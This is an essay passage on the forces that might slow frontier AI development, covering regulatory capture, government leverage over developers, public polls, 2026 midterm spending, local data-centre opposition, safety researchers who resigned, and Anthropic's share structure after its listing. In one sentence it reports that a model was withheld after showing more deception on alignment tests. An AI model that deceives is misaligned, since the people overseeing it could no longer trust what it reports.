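The case for this worry is strong whatever Anthropic's motives are. Audits, lawyers and security teams cost a small company almost as much as a large one. If they cost $10 million a year, a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on them, while for Anthropic the expense would be negligible. Regulators also need technical advice, and the leading developers employ most of the people who can give it. A rule that lets officials reverse a release would be especially hard on open-weight developers,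 who cannot recall their models. These developers also offer the cheapest alternative to the companies asking for regulation. Even a rule that slowed every developer equally would help the current leaders, because nobody would overtake them.

The history of US airline regulation supports the argument. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which companies could fly between states, and from 1950 to 1974 it approved none of the 79 applications it received from firms that wanted to start a major scheduled airline. Congress eventually abolished the board, and new airlines entered the market.

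Amodei replied to Sacks that California's law exempted developers with less than $500 million in revenue and that many start-ups are Anthropic's customers. A high threshold addresses the complaint about small companies reasonably well, though a start-up that hoped to reach the frontier would still have to comply once it grew. Published criteria and independent testers would make it harder for the largest companies to shape the rules in private. In the race models, having fewer competitors usually makes a catastrophe less likely, so a barrier to entry could improve safety somewhat while raising prices and reducing choice.

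Capture can also make a regulator too lenient, and the evidence from 2026 points more to this. Anthropic's lobbyists backed a bill with weak rules, which would be odd if the company wanted tough ones to keep out rivals. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Regulators then grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States. Westover and Sheffield fear a similar arrangement in AI, where companies would continue to take risks "but now with a stamp of approval".

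### When the state abuses its power

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays a different objection, from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. This is unfair to Amodei's June essay, which proposed safeguards against political favouritism, but it raises a real problem, because an official who can block a dangerous model can also threaten to block a safe one unless its developer does what the government wants.

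The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that this risk is more than theoretical. Judge Lin found that the government had punished the company for what it said about AI safety. Had officials also been able to withhold permission for Anthropic's next model, they could have threatened its whole business instead of a contract worth one day of its revenue. The company might then have dropped its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

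Amodei worries that advanced AI would make a repressive government much more powerful. A fully automated army might obey an illegal order that human soldiers may refuse. An AI system could also combine scattered records to infer private details about every citizen. He wants the law to ban fully autonomous weapons within the United States and to stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk. He also thinks anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. A nationalised project would need such protections most, since officials would directly control the most capable models.

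A narrower blocking power would be harder to abuse. Amodei would limit it to his four kinds of risk and require evidence from an independent tester. Congress could also require the government to publish its reasons and give the company a right to appeal. These protections depend partly on judges who are willing to question the government on national security. The appeals court in Washington accepted that the Pentagon had skipped some procedures, but considered this harmless because the outcome would have been the same.

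Appeals also take time. Nine months after the Pentagon's formal notices, the courts have not settled the dispute, and a leading developer can train a new generation of models in less time. Making a company withhold a model until its case ended would let a hostile official destroy its lead even with a weak case, but letting it release the model in the meantime would leave the public unprotected if the model were dangerous. Judges can act faster when necessary, and Lin suspended one of the designations about three weeks after the notices. But she could rely on public statements by the president and the defense secretary, whereas a case about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would depend on disputed and probably secret test results.

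## Pressure from voters, employees and investors

AI developers depend on voters, employees and investors, although no individual in these groups can order them to stop a training run. Voters choose the officials who make the rules, and in many places they can block data centres. Researchers can quit, and investors can put their money elsewhere. Such threats attract attention quickly, but they affect the pace of AI only if a company or government acts differently as a result.

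### Polls on slowing down

In a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten adults thought it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

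The question did not specify whether "too fast" meant research, release or adoption. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He might want slower adoption and have no opinion about training runs.

YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September, days after Amodei's essay on pacing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people generally wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. These goals may be compatible, and Amodei shares both, but the poll cannot show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

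In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully to manage the risks or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Voters were divided over who should oversee it, with 28% naming the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Most voters therefore support politicians who promise caution, but they may not support a proposal for a particular regulator.

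### Money and votes in the midterms

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Much of the money on both sides therefore came from frontier developers or people with a stake in them.

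NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 candidates won. They include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

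Both networks cared most about a June Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him, nearly a quarter of its total. He lost despite the larger sum spent for him, so money alone does not explain the result. But other legislators may still conclude that writing an AI law will draw heavy spending against them.

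By autumn the industry's money had become less useful. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that The Intercept found only 5% of the two largest networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republican incumbents, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

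It is hard to say how many votes AI changed, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Yet HR NEWS had reported days earlier that voters did not rank AI high among the issues deciding their vote. People probably call an issue important more readily when a pollster asks about it directly, and the exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, which affect electricity bills.

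The elections did give supporters of regulation more votes in Congress, though Trump can veto any bill they pass.

### Land and electricity

Local governments can refuse the land and permits that a data centre needs. Opponents blocked or delayed 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*). The number of opposition groups doubled to 833 across 49 states. The total counts a short delay the same as a refusal, so it does not show how much computing power developers lost.

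In February the city council of San Marcos, Texas, rejected a rezoning request for a 200-megawatt data centre, and Tulsa later paused data centre construction until the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects* reports that voters in a small Missouri town removed half their council over a data centre. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Some governments now set restrictions before anyone proposes a project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

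New York went furthest. On 14 July Governor Hochul ordered officials to deny permits to new "hyperscale" data centres until the projects pass an environmental and economic review. The order runs until July 2027.

The refusal of a single site can matter to a developer. The San Marcos site could have powered about 140,000 H100s, or 8% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, assuming each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. But the developer can look for another site, and states such as Texas still attract many projects. EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* describes shortages of power and workers as a bigger obstacle than local opposition.

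Even a national shortage might slow research only slightly, since modest cuts in computing power cause short delays in Gan's model. Frontier developers could also outbid other users for the remaining data centres. Residents mostly object to electricity prices, water use and noise, so a company that solves those problems can build as fast as before. Local opposition influences where companies build, but so far it has been a weak and largely unintended check on frontier research.

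### Researchers who quit

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views. Coxon had worked on pre-training at both companies but spent only four months at Anthropic and left before owning any of its shares. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was warning about what the company would do as the race became closer.

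Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic defended its record, saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Within a week, two Google DeepMind safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced that they were leaving too.

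David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models during three and a half years at OpenAI. In *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he criticised the company's practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes occasional failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wants laboratories to work more like nuclear plants, with slower planning and several independent layers of protection, and thinks the incentive to do so has to come from outside. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

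OpenAI had done this five days before the essay, so the essay cannot have caused it. On 28 September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception.

The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to judge. No company has said it changed a training run because somebody resigned. Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after the resignation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were soon working on a joint standards body. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the three companies had already been cooperating for weeks, and the summer's hacking incidents had given all of them reasons to act.

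Coxon wanted a pause, but Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the companies saw his post as a chance to present themselves as cautious and promote their own plans for oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that the companies are more comfortable with talk of extinction than with talk of surveillance, military use or hacking that has already happened.

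Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026) called on safety-minded employees to quit. Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, wrote that he had once dismissed warnings because he needed to believe his work was harmless. The usual reply is that careful people do more good by staying. Coxon said staff at Anthropic understand the risks but think they have to get there first because no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026).

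That reply is only convincing if careful employees can change decisions. They sometimes can, since someone ran the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. People who quit can also continue to work on oversight, as Engels now does at METR. But a few departures barely reduce the workforce of a company with thousands of employees. A mass resignation could slow a laboratory considerably, and would have the most effect soon, before AI does more of the researchers' work.

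In November Coxon told AFP that "the only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action" (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, The Standard, 2026).

### What Anthropic's shareholders can require

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and another $26 billion privately from companies including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Most of these private investors sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so they have little reason to ask for a slowdown.

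NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders control | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | Generally none |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes its own group of directors |

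The co-founders own only about 10% of Anthropic, but they could refuse to slow down or speed up even if every public investor voted for it.

The trust is supposed to be independent of both. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the share they control, and according to the filing, they elect a majority of the board. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates a seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent, and the founders will probably control that committee. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself. If it thought he was moving too fast, it would need the votes of its three directors and a seventh whom the founders had accepted.

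Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but the law sets no weight for each. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so a group of wealthy safety advocates could qualify. But they would probably lose, because courts accept almost any balance chosen by informed directors who have no conflict of interest.

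The same freedom protects directors who choose to slow down. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner, because they owed shareholders the best price. A public benefit corporation's board can consider more than price. Anthropic has also warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, so they would struggle to claim that it had deceived them if it did. Public benefit status therefore allows directors to pause for a long time, but doesn't require them to pause at all.

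Shareholders with few votes can raise a problem publicly, but founders can ignore them. At Meta, activist investors spent years raising children's safety at annual meetings while the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Investors have more influence when a company needs new money. Anthropic has just raised over $107 billion, which weakens this influence for now, but its computing commitments are more than eight times that sum. If investors made safety a condition of the next share sale or loan, the founders could not use their votes to override it.

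### The statement against Anthropic

The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, tried to influence investors directly by publishing a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." It accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's signatories also objected to Anthropic's February decision to drop its pledge to pause, and the center accused the company of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

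At least 80 prominent people had signed by then, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026)). Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance quickly, signed too. A group this broad attracts attention, but its members could hardly agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement is a judgment of the company's conduct, not a test of its models.

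Anthropic did not answer immediately. In a message on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not address the charges one by one, but in October he had answered similar criticism by listing decisions that involved sacrifices for Anthropic, such as supporting SB 53, delaying Mythos and resisting the Pentagon. Zvi agrees that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced some of these decisions. None of the decisions replaces the pledge Anthropic dropped, and dropping it is the critics' best-documented complaint.

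Investors did not seem to mind the statement, as the shares opened 34% above the offer price the next day. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that they fell below it within days, but investors were also worried about the cost of AI infrastructure across the industry. The statement also cannot explain the training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November, because the company had already disclosed that decision in October.

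### Does the public know enough to decide?

Critics of public pressure can point out that few voters know what a training run is and that many blame AI for their electricity bills. A viral post can make a danger seem more certain than the evidence supports, and a government that reacts to it might ban something harmless or miss the real problem. Even experts on frontier models disagree about how dangerous the models are.

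Disagreement among experts is also a reason to ask the public. Experts can estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe or cure a disease, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for a chance at a cure. Developers who stand to earn a fortune are badly placed to decide this for the people who bear the risk. Once a surgeon has explained the dangers of an operation, a patient has the right to refuse it, even without medical training. The comparison is imperfect because a society cannot get everyone's consent, and people who are ill now may lose a great deal if cures are delayed. Elected governments exist partly to settle such conflicts, and the public can decide how much risk to accept while specialists work out the rules.

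A citizens' assembly could deal with poor information. Randomly chosen members of the public get time to question experts before making recommendations. Belgium held an assembly on AI with 60 people in 2024, but their recommendations were only advisory. No assembly on frontier AI is publicly known to have had a defined process for its recommendations to lead to a decision about the pace of development.

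Ireland's parliament agreed in advance that a committee of both houses would consider the recommendations of a 99-member citizens' assembly on abortion. The committee backed most of them, and in May 2018 voters approved the resulting constitutional change by about two to one. An assembly on AI could similarly propose a limit on training to a legislature that had promised to vote on it. The process would need to be faster, because Ireland's took about 19 months from the assembly's first meeting to the referendum, and a frontier developer can produce three generations of models in that time.
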